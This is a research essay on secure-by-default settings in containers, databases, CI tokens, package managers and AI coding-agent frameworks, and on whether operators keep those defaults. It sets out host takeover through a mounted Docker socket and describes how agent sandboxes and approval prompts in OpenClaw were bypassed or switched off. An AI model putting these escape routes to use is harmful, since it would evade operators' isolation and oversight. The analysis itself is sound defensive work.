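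The `--privileged` flag removes most of the barriers at once. According to Karlsson's *docs*, a revision of Docker's manual, the container gets every capability and access to all the host's devices, and it loses the system-call filter and the AppArmor profile. The flag exists for special cases such as running Docker inside Docker. The manual warns that a container with this flag "is not a securely sandboxed process" and recommends adding single capabilities instead. Someone who needs one extra permission can add only that capability, but `--privileged` is easier to remember and nearly always works.

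A mounted Docker socket gives away as much without any flag. Docker has a background program, the daemon, that starts containers and runs as root unless the operator chooses otherwise. It takes its orders through a socket, a special file on the host. Operators sometimes make this file available inside a container so that a build tool can start other containers. An attacker who controls the build tool can then take over the host in three steps:

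1. Ask the daemon to start a second container.
2. Tell it to share the host's entire file system with that container, which Docker permits without restricting what the container may change.
3. Use the second container to edit any file on the host, such as the list of people who may log in.

The first container needs no special capabilities, because the daemon carries out its requests. According to iximiuz Labs, a training site, Docker does not check authorization for these requests by default, so anyone who can reach the socket can give the daemon any command. An agent sandbox built on Docker has the same weakness if the agent can reach the socket.

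Docker is stricter about remote access. If an operator exposes the daemon to the network over HTTP without TLS, it refuses to start.

### Docker's mixed defaults

| Setting | Docker's default | What a stricter setting might break |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Keeps 14 and removes the rest | Some network tools, if Docker also removed the right to create raw network packets |
| System-call filter | On, blocking about 44 of more than 300 calls | Programs that make other unusual calls |
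| User namespace | Off | Programs that need root's powers on the host, or files they share with it |
| User inside the container | Root, unless the image names another | Programs that write to root's directories |
| Daemon | Runs as root | Features that depend on the daemon having root's powers |

Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* names the 14 capabilities on Docker's list. They include one that lets a program ignore file permissions and one that lets it create raw packets, which it can use to impersonate other machines on a network. Most web applications need neither. Docker's list is therefore closer to the smallest set that suits nearly all programs than to least privilege for any particular one.

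The most useful comparison is between the default system-call filter and support for user namespaces. Docker 1.10 added both in early 2016, but its developers turned on only the filter.

Shared files probably account for much of the difference. If the kernel translates a container's user IDs, files the container creates in a shared directory belong to an unfamiliar user on the host, and it may be unable to read files that were already there. Kubernetes' developers had the same problem. They had to rewrite the owner of every file, which could make large volumes very slow to start, until Linux 5.12 added a way to translate ownership when a directory is attached. The filter had no comparable effect on ordinary programs.

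### How Docker could turn the filter on for everyone

Frazelle, who added the filter to Docker, feared it would break other people's software. Before the release, she ran every Dockerfile on GitHub under the new filter. A Dockerfile contains the instructions for building an image, so this in effect tested most of the public software that people ran in Docker. She recorded which system calls failed with a permission error and put the results in a searchable database. In *How to use the new Docker Seccomp profiles* (2016), she also asked users to try the filter early and confirm that their containers "work as before".

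The release went well by her account, and the filter's design helps explain why. Many of the calls it blocks, such as those that restart the machine or load code into the kernel, also require capabilities that Docker had already removed, so programs that depended on those calls would have failed anyway. Docker describes the filter as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". A stricter list would involve a trade-off with compatibility, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 8. Linux Capabilities and Seccomp*.

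The first version of the filter was awkward to opt out of. An operator could grant a container an extra capability, but the filter still blocked the calls that went with it. The operator then had to write a custom filter, which Frazelle admitted was "not the most sane thing in the world", or turn the filter off for that container. Docker's developers later fixed this in *Align default seccomp profile with selected capabilities*, which made the filter allow the calls that each granted capability needs, so operators could grant one without disabling the rest of the filter.

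They have since tightened the filter to also block `io_uring`, a fast way of reading and writing data, because attackers could use flaws in `io_uring` to break out of containers. They also blocked access to the kernel's cryptographic functions through sockets in response to a 2026 vulnerability. Operators who keep the default get such changes when they update, but anyone who made a custom copy in 2016 has to add them by hand.

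A distributor could still remove Docker's default protection. *Docker not built with seccomp*, a report on Ubuntu's bug tracker, Launchpad, found that Ubuntu's own Docker package left out the seccomp filter, although Ubuntu's kernels supported it. The reporter pointed to an attack on a serious 2016 kernel flaw that worked against Ubuntu's package but failed against Docker's own, because the filter blocked a system call the attack needed. Users could easily have assumed that both packages gave them the same protection.

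### Kubernetes leaves the choice to each cluster

Large organisations often start their containers with Kubernetes, which switches off the filter that the underlying container software would otherwise apply. The same image can therefore run with a filter when a developer tests it in Docker but without one in production.

In 2016 Frazelle wrote the code that let Kubernetes users choose a filter, hoping the project would eventually turn one on by default. Five years later, Kubernetes still ran containers without a filter unless users chose one (Kubernetes 2021). Its developers called this "totally fine" for upgrades and backwards compatibility, but said they should fix it in the long term.

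Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021) proposed letting administrators apply the container software's own filter to every workload that doesn't specify one. The feature became stable in version 1.27, but it stays off until an administrator changes a setting on each machine, because it could break workloads that had always run without a filter. The proposal advises administrators to test their applications first, write exceptions for those that fail, and then turn on the filter one machine at a time.

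Frazelle had done that testing once for everybody, at least for public images. Kubernetes leaves this testing to each administrator. One good reason is that many clusters run private programs that outsiders can't test, much as Python's developers couldn't inspect the servers on company networks. But clusters stay unfiltered if their administrators never do the testing.

Kubernetes' developers considered writing their own filter but chose to rely on the ones that came with the container software, which saved them from maintaining another. As a result, the filter's contents can also vary between container products and versions.

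User namespaces have followed a similar course. Kubernetes (2025) announced version 1.33 with the headline "User Namespaces enabled by default!", meaning that administrators no longer had to unlock the feature. A pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes starts together, still gets a user namespace only if its author writes `hostUsers: false`. This did not change when the feature became stable in version 1.36 in April 2026.

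Kubernetes has used "default" in this way for three features:

| Feature | Available without unlocking since | What someone must still do |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter for all workloads | Version 1.25 | Turn it on for each machine |
| User namespaces for pods | Version 1.33 | Request one for each pod |
| Kubernetes' own machine software without root | Version 1.37 | Set up the machine to run it that way |

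The last of these limits the damage from flaws in the software that manages containers. Kubernetes (2026) cites a recent flaw in containerd, a widely used program for running containers, where labels on a malicious image could make containerd execute commands on the host.

None of the three meets the definition of a secure default, because each takes effect only when someone chooses it. Version 1.37, from August 2026, didn't change that for filters or pods' user namespaces. *Kubernetes 1.37* (Jimenez Cerrada, 2026) lists 19 changes with security implications, and neither setting is among them.

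The risk of breaking applications is a weaker reason to leave user namespaces off by default than it once was. Kubernetes' developers say applications run without changes unless they need privileges on the host. But the machines must have a recent Linux kernel and suitable container software, and in 2025 the feature didn't yet work with NFS, a common system for sharing files over a network. A project that supports thousands of differently built clusters can't assume they all meet these conditions.

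### From Pod Security Policy to namespace labels

Administrators can also block pods configured with too many privileges. For years, the built-in way to do this was an optional feature called Pod Security Policy. Kubernetes deprecated it in version 1.21 and removed it in version 1.25, according to Sidero Labs, a company that makes an operating system for Kubernetes.

The replacement has three levels. "Privileged" allows everything, "baseline" blocks the most dangerous settings, such as privileged containers, and "restricted" also blocks containers that run as root. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* explains that administrators choose a level by labelling a namespace, a named section of a cluster that is unrelated to Linux namespaces. They can first set the label to warn about violations or log them, then start rejecting pods once they have dealt with those violations.

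Every current cluster has this control. In an official test from Kubernetes (2021), an administrator labels a new namespace "restricted" and tries to start a privileged container, which Kubernetes rejects. Without the label, Kubernetes accepts the same container. *Making Pod Security Standards the Default in Kubernetes* (2023), a post by an administrator who thought this inadequate, describes how to enforce a security level on new namespaces.

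An administrator who relied on the old policies and upgraded without adding labels would therefore have lost the protection they provided. Exemptions can also be broader than they look. Controllers, which are automated parts of Kubernetes, create most pods on users' behalf. Exempting a controller's account in effect exempts every user who can create pods through that controller.

Downstream projects can choose different defaults. Sidero Labs' Talos Linux applies the baseline level to every namespace except the one for Kubernetes' own components, so it rejects an ordinary user's request for a privileged container, although the upstream code is the same.

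### OpenShift refuses root and Podman does without it

Red Hat accepted much more breakage in OpenShift, its commercial distribution of Kubernetes. By default, OpenShift doesn't let ordinary workloads run as root. It gives each project a range of high user IDs and starts containers under one of them, whatever user the image specifies.

Many public images failed under this rule because their authors had built and tested them as root. A typical web server image would stop when it tried to write to a directory that only root could change. The author can fix the image by making such directories writable for a group that OpenShift assigns to every container. An administrator who can't wait for that fix can let one workload's account use any user ID, including root's.

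Red Hat could impose this default because it controls the product and supports the customers who run into trouble. The default also gave image authors who wanted OpenShift's users a reason to adapt. But Red Hat couldn't make other distributors follow, and an author who tested only with Docker would never see the problem.

Podman, another Red Hat project, avoids the conflict. It accepts most of the same commands as Docker but has no central daemon running as root. When an ordinary user starts a container, Podman creates a user namespace that maps root inside the container to that user on the host. A program written to run as root can still install software and change files within the container. If it escapes, it has only that user's rights on the host.

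The privileged flag also does less harm when an ordinary user starts a container with Podman. Red Hat shows that the flag exposes parts of the `/proc` directory that Podman normally hides. Programs can use this directory to inspect and adjust the kernel, but the container still can't do anything on the host that the user couldn't. Running Podman through sudo removes this protection, because root in the container is then root on the host.

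Docker also offers a rootless mode, but operators have to opt in. Its other option remaps the containers' user IDs but leaves the daemon running as root, according to Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*. Docker also sells business customers stronger isolation based on user namespaces (Docker, 2024).

### How a template carries its author's settings

Few operators write container settings from scratch. Most copy a manifest, the file that describes a workload to Kubernetes, or install a Helm chart, a package of manifest templates with values already filled in. Suppose a developer can't get a storage tool to work on a test cluster, adds `privileged: true`, and publishes the chart. The developer's deliberate choice is now the default for everyone who installs the chart, and they will run a privileged container unless they change that line.

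Templates can also keep later improvements from taking effect. The Kubernetes filter setting applies only to workloads that don't specify a filter. When an administrator turns the setting on, those workloads get the filter the next time they restart. A workload stays unfiltered if its author wrote `Unconfined`, perhaps years ago to silence an error. PayPal's programmers had the same problem with libcurl, where two unnecessary lines overrode a safe default.

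Leaving a line out of a template is also risky, because the result then depends on where the template runs. If a manifest doesn't name a user, the container runs as the user specified in the image, or as root if the image doesn't specify one either. Docker says that most people start this way. The program then has root even though neither the manifest's author nor the image's author chose it, and the operator may not know that either of them could have named another user.

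An operator can override the user set in a container image by naming another in the Kubernetes manifest. Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* recommends doing this for images that other people built, but warns that the program may then lack access to its own files.

### What researchers have found in published templates

Researchers can examine public manifests far more easily than running clusters. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) describes a study in which Rahman and colleagues categorized the security faults in more than 2,000 manifests from 92 open-source repositories. *The Kubernetes Security Landscape* (2024) reports that, in research of this kind, 58% of the faults were unencrypted web connections, 16% were passwords or other secrets written into the file, and 10% were missing security contexts.

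A security context is the part of a manifest that sets the container's user, capabilities and system-call filter. If it is missing, the container gets the defaults of the image and the cluster. The 10% figure is a share of the faults, not of the manifests, so it doesn't show how often the security context is left out. It also doesn't show how many of those containers ran as root, because an image can specify a non-root user.

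Another study cited in *The Kubernetes Security Landscape* examined 5,193 manifest changes in 38 repositories. It concluded that developers greatly under-report security faults, and found that nine of the repositories still had at least one publicly visible fault.

*Inside Job* (2025) focused on network settings. The researchers deployed 287 open-source applications from six organisations on a cluster and found 634 misconfigurations, an average of 2.2 per application. Existing tools couldn't detect most of them. After the researchers reported the faults, the organisations fixed more than 30 applications. Such a repair protects everyone who installs the template afterwards, but people who copied the old version have to find out about the repair themselves.

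In May 2025, Microsoft's security researchers warned that the default Helm charts of several open-source applications exposed them to the internet with weak or no authentication. One was Apache Pinot, a database for analysing large amounts of data. A careless template can endanger many installations in this way, but the researchers gave only examples and did not estimate how common such charts are.

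*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) rated most of the faults it examined as having limited operational impact, and only a very small subset as serious. The descriptions of pods and Deployments (which tell Kubernetes how many copies of a pod to run) had the highest share of medium and severe faults. Most of these concerned access and privileges or the security of images and networks. A simple count of faults therefore understates the importance of container privileges.

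### Which defaults succeeded?

Docker turned on the reduced capability set and the system-call filter by default, and both are still on a decade later. It didn't enable user namespaces or run containers as an ordinary user by default. These choices closely match how much each default was expected to break, which supports the prediction that a secure default does better when complying with it takes little work. OpenShift shows that a default requiring more work can also ship if one company controls the product and helps its customers adapt.

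It is harder to tell whether operators keep the strict defaults. The studies of manifests cover Kubernetes, so they miss people who start containers directly with Docker, where the filter is on. They also don't capture exceptions administrators make on their own clusters, such as permission to run as root on OpenShift. Most operators have little reason to remove the filter because it interrupts almost nobody, but this is inferred from its design rather than measured.

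Container projects have a poor record of sharing secure defaults. Docker, Kubernetes, OpenShift and Podman give the same image different protection, and Ubuntu's Docker package once differed from Docker's own. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes configuration checklists, tells Kubernetes administrators to turn on the seccomp filter, as Tenable's *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true* records. Organisations that don't audit themselves against the checklist get whatever their distributor and templates set.

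## Three further cases and a comparison of all seven

Four cases are a small number for testing a theory, so this section adds three more: databases open to the internet, the access tokens that GitHub gives to automated jobs, and scripts that run when someone installs a JavaScript package. The databases are especially useful because researchers can count from outside how many installations strangers can access.

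### Databases open to the internet

A database that listens only on its machine's loopback address accepts connections only from programs on that machine. If it listens on every address, requires no password and has no firewall in front of it, anyone on the internet can read or delete its contents. MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch all once shipped without requiring a password, and MongoDB and Redis also listened on every address.

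A user reported MongoDB's default in February 2012, and the developers took more than two years to change it, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a post by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected servers and devices. MongoDB's release notes show that from version 2.6, the new default, which accepted only local connections, applied just to the official packages for the main Linux families. The developers extended it to every copy of the program in version 3.6, as MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017) records, and added a switch, `--bind_ip_all`, that undoes it.

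After the first change, Shodan still counted nearly 30,000 MongoDB servers without access control in July 2015 and at least 35,000 that December. The most common version in December was 3.0.7, which was released after the safe default was introduced. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* suggested that people were loosening the setting, or upgrading the program while keeping an old configuration file. Some may also have installed a copy that didn't come from the official packages and so never had the safe default.

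Criminals then began wiping open databases and demanding money for the data. In January 2017, Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) reported about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, half of them held for ransom. Nine years later, Morag's *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back* (2026) found more than 200,000 visible servers. Only 3,100 of them, about 1.5%, had no access restrictions, and attackers had already wiped 1,416 of those.

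The new default probably contributed to this low share, but the attacks also gave owners a strong reason to secure their servers or shut them down. Totals from different scanners are also hard to compare. A month after Shodan's first count, the security firm BinaryEdge found more than 39,000 open MongoDB databases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015).

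Redis offers a better test because scans of Redis servers can be split by version. Its creator, who writes as antirez, doubted that listening only locally would help, since people who couldn't connect would configure Redis to listen on every address. Version 3.2 introduced "protected mode" instead. If the operator has set neither a password nor an address to listen on, Redis answers programs on the same machine and sends everyone else an error message. The message explains the danger and lists several ways to allow connections, including setting a password.

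A few months after that release, antirez, in *An Overview of Redis Security*, reported that 2,426 servers on Shodan were refusing outsiders in this way and that only three servers running version 3.2 were open. Four years later, Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) counted the servers in protected mode and listed the most common versions among the open ones. Together these figures give a rough measure of how well the default had lasted:

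| Reachable Redis servers, version 3.2 or later, with no password | A few months after release | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused outsiders | 2,426 | 9,255 |
| Open to anyone | 3 | At least 6,047 |
| Share open | 0.1% | About 40% |

The two scans used different methods, and neither could detect servers behind a firewall, so 40% is not the share of all operators who lost the protection. But the difference is probably too large for scanning methods alone to explain.

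*The Number of Unsecured Redis Servers Keeps Declining* (Haber, 2020), published on the Redis company's blog on 2 April 2020, stated that administrators of newer open servers must have deliberately disabled protected mode. A day later, *Bring back protected mode* (itamarhaber, 2020) asked the maintainers of the official Redis container image to restore the mode because the image switched it off. Operators using the image could therefore run an open server without disabling protected mode themselves.

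The image's maintainers had a practical reason. Each container usually has its own network address, so Redis treats a request from another container as coming from outside, and protected mode would block most ordinary uses. Docker's network normally blocks connections from outside, but that protection ends when an operator opens the container's port to the internet. One maintainer suggested accepting connections only from private network addresses, and in June 2022 he was still asking about progress.

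Other template authors also overrode secure defaults. antirez heard of virtual machine images whose installation scripts removed protected mode because users found it annoying. Morag found 763 container images on Docker Hub that configured MongoDB to listen on every address. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. By October 2025, 57% of the cloud environments examined in Wiz's *RediShell* installed Redis as a container image, and about 60,000 Redis servers on the internet had no password.

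Elasticsearch, a search database, changed last. Its maker, Elastic, had included free security features for years but left them off by default, then spent a year making them easier to set up. In version 8.0, released at the beginning of 2022 (Java Advent, 2022), Elastic turned on passwords and encryption by default and had the program create the necessary certificates when it first starts. That removed most of the work that had discouraged people from using the security features. We would need a count by version, like the one for Redis, to tell whether fewer servers are open as a result.

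### Workflow tokens on GitHub

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, lets projects use workflows to automate tasks such as testing each proposed change. Every workflow receives a temporary credential called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. If the token grants write access to the project, malicious code running in any of the workflow's steps can alter the project's source code. This is a real risk because most workflows use plug-ins written by strangers.

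At first, the token had write access by default. In April 2021, GitHub introduced a `permissions` field for individual workflows and a read-only setting for whole projects or organisations, but left that default unchanged (GitHub, 2021). GitHub noted that read access is enough for a workflow that only copies and builds the code.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 projects and concluded that 99.8% had more access than they should. Only 900 workflows used the new field, and 62% of those set it to read-only.

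The study is good evidence that hardly anyone had adopted the field, but weaker evidence about how many tokens were needlessly powerful. The researchers stopped looking for projects in July 2021, three months after the field appeared, when few developers had had time to use it. They also found projects by searching for changes that workflows had made on GitHub, which favoured workflows that needed to write something. And a workflow without the field could still have had a read-only token if an administrator had chosen the new setting.

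Koishybayev and colleagues reported that GitHub's rival GitLab gave jobs in its built-in service no write access to the code unless a developer supplied a separate key, whereas Jenkins, another rival, allowed writing by default.

In February 2023, GitHub made read-only tokens the default but exempted every existing organisation and project (GitHub, 2023). The exemption also covers some new projects, because a project inherits its organisation's setting. If an organisation joined in 2020 and never changed the setting, a project it creates today still starts with a token that can write.

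Four months later, GitHub (2023) acknowledged that many workflows still had write access only because of their default settings. It released a tool that monitors a workflow as it runs and recommends the minimum permissions it needs. This makes it easier to restrict permissions in an old project, but someone still has to decide to do it.

### Install scripts in JavaScript packages

JavaScript developers download libraries with a package manager. npm is the standard one, and pnpm, Yarn, Bun and Deno compete with it. A package can include scripts that run as soon as it is installed. Some compile code for the developer's machine, but a malicious one can steal passwords before the developer has used the library.

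pnpm stopped running these scripts by default in version 10, released in January 2025. Bun and Deno had also made most of them opt-in by then, although Bun trusted a built-in list of popular packages, while Yarn still ran them. That September, a worm called Shai-Hulud used install scripts to steal developers' credentials and publish infected versions of their other packages. A second wave followed in November.

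npm changed on 8 July 2026 with version 12, ending sixteen years of running the scripts automatically, according to Stéphane Robert's blog. The worms may have hastened npm's decision, but they came too late to explain pnpm's.

npm's developers prepared users in two steps. npm (2026) first added the tools for approving scripts without changing what ran, then switched the default in the next major version. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), published by npm's owner, told developers how to list the scripts that the new version would block. This resembles the way Red Hat let administrators test Python's certificate check before it became the default.

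The opt-out applies only to the packages a project lists as allowed to run scripts, so approving one that compiles code doesn't approve the rest. According to npm's documentation, programs installed for the whole machine have no project file to hold such a list, so users have to approve their scripts in another way. If a script isn't approved, npm skips it, prints a warning and completes the installation, according to Socket, a security company. Users can choose a stricter setting that stops with an error instead. Continuing with a warning avoids breaking automated builds, but a package that needed its script may fail later, when the cause is harder to spot.

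npm also had to close less obvious routes. Attackers had started using a file called `binding.gyp`, which made npm run a build step even if the package listed no script. Packages fetched directly from a code repository could run code even when a user had turned scripts off. In February 2026, GitHub released a switch against the second problem but left the old behaviour in place until version 12, for backward compatibility.

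### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Cost of compliance | Gatekeeper | Breadth of opt-out | Legacy exemption | Trigger for change | Shipped | Kept | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate checks | Low on the public web, higher for mail and private networks | None for curl or Python, Google Play for Android apps | One connection to a whole machine | Some, including older Android apps | Developers' arguments and repeated flaws | For web connections, but not Python's mail | Mixed on Android | Widely for web connections |
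| sudo passwords | Repeated prompts, and a barrier to unattended scripts | Each distributor, for its own system | One command to every user | Raspberry Pi OS | User requests and fear of intruders | On most systems, but not cloud images | Unknown | Widely |
| Package signing | Low for users, high for individual authors | Distributions and Maven Central | One package or repository to a whole machine | Temporary, for scripts using `apt-get` | Planned tightening by distributors | By apt and RPM, but not PyPI or Docker Hub | Unknown | By distributions, but not registries |
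| Container privileges | Low for Docker's filter, high for running without root | Red Hat, within OpenShift | One capability to nearly all isolation | Kubernetes left its filter off for everyone | Developers' own initiative | In part | Unknown | Poorly |
| Open databases | Low on one machine, high across machines | None | One address to every address | Old configuration files still apply | User reports and published attacks | Yes, but not in Redis's container image | Well at first for Redis, then much less | Yes, in different forms |
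| Workflow tokens | Low for building and testing | GitHub | One workflow to a whole organisation | All existing organisations and projects | GitHub's view that the old default was too permissive | For new organisations | Unknown | In part |
| Install scripts | Low, except for packages that compile code | None over rival package managers | One package to all packages | None for anyone who upgrades npm | Attacks through packages | By pnpm and npm | Unknown | By most |

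The "kept" column has the fewest entries because only the Android and Redis studies measured whether people left a default on. The cases are therefore mostly useful for testing why projects ship defaults and copy each other.

Most of the cases fit the **easy compliance** explanation, that projects turn on secure defaults when users can comply with little effort. Docker turned on the filter, which broke little, and left off user namespaces, which broke shared files. Elastic made security easier before requiring it. OpenShift doesn't fit, because Red Hat shipped a default that stopped many public images from working. Python's mail check doesn't fit either, because it remains off even though certificates have become free. The more specific prediction, that operators keep silent checks more often than ones that interrupt them, remains untested because nobody has counted how many people disable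 sudo's prompt.

**Gatekeepers** helped when they made a practice compulsory. Nearly all authors signed their packages on Maven Central, which required it, and almost none did on PyPI, which didn't. But curl, Docker, Redis and pnpm all shipped strict defaults without a gatekeeper forcing them to. GitHub had complete control over its tokens, yet it waited almost two years after introducing the read-only option to make it the default, and then exempted existing customers, apparently because it didn't want to annoy them.

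**Narrow opt-outs** have less support than the theory suggested. Android developers could allow unencrypted connections to a single server, but most who used the configuration file to allow such connections allowed them everywhere. MongoDB lets an operator name one address, but hundreds of published images are configured with all of them. These figures don't settle the prediction, which concerned the share of risky actions that remain checked. Researchers could measure that share using npm's new lists, which many projects publish, by comparing the packages each project approves with all the packages it uses that contain install scripts.

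The prediction about **rivals moving together** is the hardest to test, because none of these projects agreed with its competitors on a date to tighten defaults. Docker, curl and pnpm each tightened theirs alone and kept the stricter settings, a better result than expected. The clearest reversal was openSUSE's first change to sudo, which followed other distributions and failed because of breakage, not competition.

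The theory also treated opting out as an operator's decision, but people who write templates, such as container images and Helm charts, often make that decision first. An image author who removes a protection saves every user a little trouble and bears none of the losses if a database is wiped. Narrower switches won't help an operator who doesn't know that someone else has already used a broad one.

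### Which comparisons come closest to showing cause?

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of the four conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, so most would have no example. The cases also aren't independent, because GitHub owns npm, and Red Hat appears in the histories of certificates, signing and containers.

These cases are also well known because something changed or went badly wrong. A small project that adopted a strict default, lost its users and disappeared would be unlikely to be included, which may be why tightening a default on its own looks so safe. The likely causes also often occurred at the same time. For example, ransom attacks on databases continued while safer versions spread.

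The early Redis count comes closest to isolating the effect of a default. It covered servers whose operators had neither blocked access from the internet nor set a password. Protected mode refused outsiders on all but three of those running version 3.2. Any extra care taken by people who upgrade quickly can't explain much of this result, because the software itself refused the outsiders. The 2020 figures suggest that the early result didn't last, but they are weaker evidence because they come from another scanner and a different mix of installations.

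The next best evidence comes from comparisons within one project, such as between Python's web and mail connections or between Docker's filter and user namespaces. These comparisons help explain why a project ships a default, but they don't show whether operators keep it.

GitHub's change could provide a clearer test than any of these. Organisations created just before and just after the February 2023 switch probably differed little except in their default token permissions. If many more of the later group still have read-only tokens, the default is the most likely reason. GitHub has the settings data needed to make that comparison.

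## Code and documentation: what agent frameworks allow by default

Python's developers and distributors took years to turn on certificate checking for most users. Agent frameworks change their defaults much faster, so a description of them can be out of date within a month.

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with models from many companies. LangGraph, CrewAI and Microsoft Agent Framework are libraries for building agents.

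| Framework and date | Shell commands | File writes | Network | Approval prompts | Sandbox | Broadest opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, November 2026 | Run on the host | Anything the owner can change | Open | Off | Off | None needed |
| Claude Code with auto mode, late 2026 | Run if a model judges them safe | Same, with extra protection for some paths | Same review | Mostly replaced by the review | Separate choice | A mode that skips nearly every check |
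| Codex, 2026 | Run inside the sandbox | Workspace only | Off | For leaving the sandbox | On | Full access without prompts |
| Gemini CLI, late 2025 | Ask first | Ask first | Open to approved commands | On | Off | One flag that approves everything |
| OpenCode, early 2026 | Run | Run inside the project, ask elsewhere | Open | Mostly off | None | None needed |
| LangGraph, late 2025 | Only through tools the developer adds | Same | Same | Only if the developer adds them | None | None needed |
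| CrewAI, late 2025 | Code execution off | Only through tools the developer adds | Same | Off | Used for code execution, if enabled | None needed for ordinary tools |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, late 2025 | Only through tools the developer adds | Same | Same | Only for functions the developer marks | None | None needed |

The last five rows are up to a year older than the others, which is long enough for any of them to have changed.

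These projects don't yet share a secure default. Only Codex runs in a sandbox by default. Claude Code uses a model to check individual actions, and Gemini CLI asks the user to approve them. OpenClaw and OpenCode run most commands without any of these protections. Someone who moves from Codex to OpenClaw goes from an agent that needs permission to use the network to one that can run any command its owner can.

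### OpenClaw before April 2026

Papers disagree about OpenClaw's defaults, though several may be right about the version they describe. The project's documentation has listed both strict and loose settings for shell commands, and the strict ones didn't always apply.

CoderClaw is a fork of OpenClaw, meaning a copy that other developers maintain separately. An early version of CoderClaw's documentation lists settings that look safe. Commands go to a sandbox by default, and commands on the host need an allow rule or a person's approval. But the sandbox itself was off by default, which had an odd result:

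1. The agent proposed a command without specifying where to run it.
2. The framework chose the default location, the sandbox.
3. The sandbox didn't exist, because the operator hadn't turned it on.
4. The command ran directly on the host without approval, because the rules for host commands applied only to commands addressed to the host.

A fork's documentation is weak evidence about the original program, since the fork's developers may have edited it. But an older page of OpenClaw's own documentation supports this account. It lists the same strict settings and adds that an explicit request for a sandbox now fails if the sandbox is missing, "instead of silently running on the gateway host". The gateway is OpenClaw's main program, which usually runs on the owner's machine.

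The security advisory *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.21-2. On Macs, an allow rule for a program called `echo` also matched any other program with that name, so an agent could run a malicious copy from the current folder without approval. According to the advisory, default installations were unaffected because they denied such commands altogether.

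The advisory's "deny" and the documentation's "allow rules plus prompts" could both have been accurate. OpenClaw combines a policy in its main configuration with one on the machine that runs the command, and the project said the stricter of the two applies. The advisory concerned Macs connected to OpenClaw as extra machines, whose local policies could have been stricter than the gateway's.

### The release that removed the prompts

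According to its release notes, OpenClaw 2026.3.31 began running commands with no specified location in a sandbox if one existed, and otherwise on the host. The release also fixed a fault in per-agent settings, so that the configured location, allow rules and prompts would "actually apply". Before the fix, an operator could have set strict rules for an agent without those rules being enforced.

The same release tightened other defaults. OpenClaw began blocking plug-in installations when its scan found dangerous code or failed to finish. It also disabled commands on a connected device until the owner approved the connection. The developers extended the time limit for answering approval prompts to 30 minutes.

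Release 2026.4.2, about two days later, made host commands run without allow rules or prompts. OpenClaw's release notes call this "YOLO mode", describe the change in one sentence, and give no reason for it.

The developers listed the prompt's removal under "Changes" and used the heading "Breaking" for two plug-ins whose settings had moved. That makes sense if a breaking change is one that stops something from working, since removing a prompt rarely does. But an operator who read only the breaking changes before updating would have missed the removal of the main check on their agent.

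The order of the releases suggests a possible reason for removing the prompts. Commands that had bypassed the host rules when the sandbox was missing were now sent explicitly to the host, where the documented default required an allow rule or an approval. Users who had never seen a prompt would have started to see them, and removing the prompts would have restored the behaviour they were used to. The April release also repaired local commands that had been failing since 2026.3.31, so the earlier release had disrupted some users. This explanation is an inference from the release notes, not the project's own account.

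OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, a later description of the program, comes closer to stating a reason. It describes the default installation as a personal assistant for "one trusted operator". Trusting the operator is a good reason not to protect the machine from them, but a weaker reason to run every command the model proposes, because prompt injection comes from web pages and messages that the operator didn't write.

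By then OpenClaw's documentation matched the program. A copy of its approvals page from after the April release describes running without approval as "now the default host behavior". The page on the command tool confirms that sandboxing was still off by default, so a new installation had neither protection.

### A reviewed mode, but the same default

In May, OpenClaw's developers introduced `auto` mode, which uses a reviewing model. They kept YOLO mode as the default, though they described it as "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". In the announcement, they left open the possibility of changing the default later if `auto` mode proved useful.

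The reviewing model gets the command, its arguments, the directory and an automatic analysis of the command's structure. It also gets the names of the environment variables but not their values, which often include passwords. The reviewing model can be different from the one doing the work, so an operator can run a small model locally and pay for a stronger one only when a command needs review.

In May, the reviewer could only allow one low-risk command or pass the decision to a person. The current version, described in OpenClaw's list of modes, can also allow medium-risk commands, and it can refuse a command and give the agent a reason. After three refusals in a row on the gateway, a person has to decide. Tests of `auto` mode from May might therefore not apply to the current version.

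The documentation added to the confusion about defaults. An earlier copy of OpenClaw's page on modes recommended `auto` under the heading "Recommended default", although the program still defaulted to `full`, so anyone who skimmed the page could have reported the wrong default.

OpenClaw tightened its default for approval prompts that nobody answers. The documentation for version 2026.5.7 was inconsistent, listing the default as "deny" in the general description and "full" in the table of default YOLO settings. By version 2026.6.9, OpenClaw listed "deny" whenever the operator hadn't chosen a setting. The change makes little difference to a default installation, which rarely prompts for approval, but it helps operators who turn prompts on and then leave the agent working overnight.

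OpenClaw 2026.8.1 let people choose read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session, with full access reserved for administrators. Existing sessions without a chosen mode kept the previous policy. But old allow rules that people had created by answering "always" stopped working after the update if they weren't tied to a directory, and people had to approve those commands again. Rules written by hand were unaffected.

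OpenClaw's main default was the same in late November 2026 as in April. Its documentation lists `full` as the default for host commands, with prompts off. For a sandbox, the default is `deny`, which the documentation defines as blocking requests to run commands on the host. This probably keeps a sandboxed agent inside its sandbox without preventing it from working there.

| Version | Documented default for host commands | What a default installation did |
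|---|---|---|
| Early versions, as CoderClaw copied them | Allow rules, with prompts for everything else | Ran commands on the host without approval |
| Up to 2026.2.21-2, on connected Macs | Deny | Refused commands sent to the Mac |
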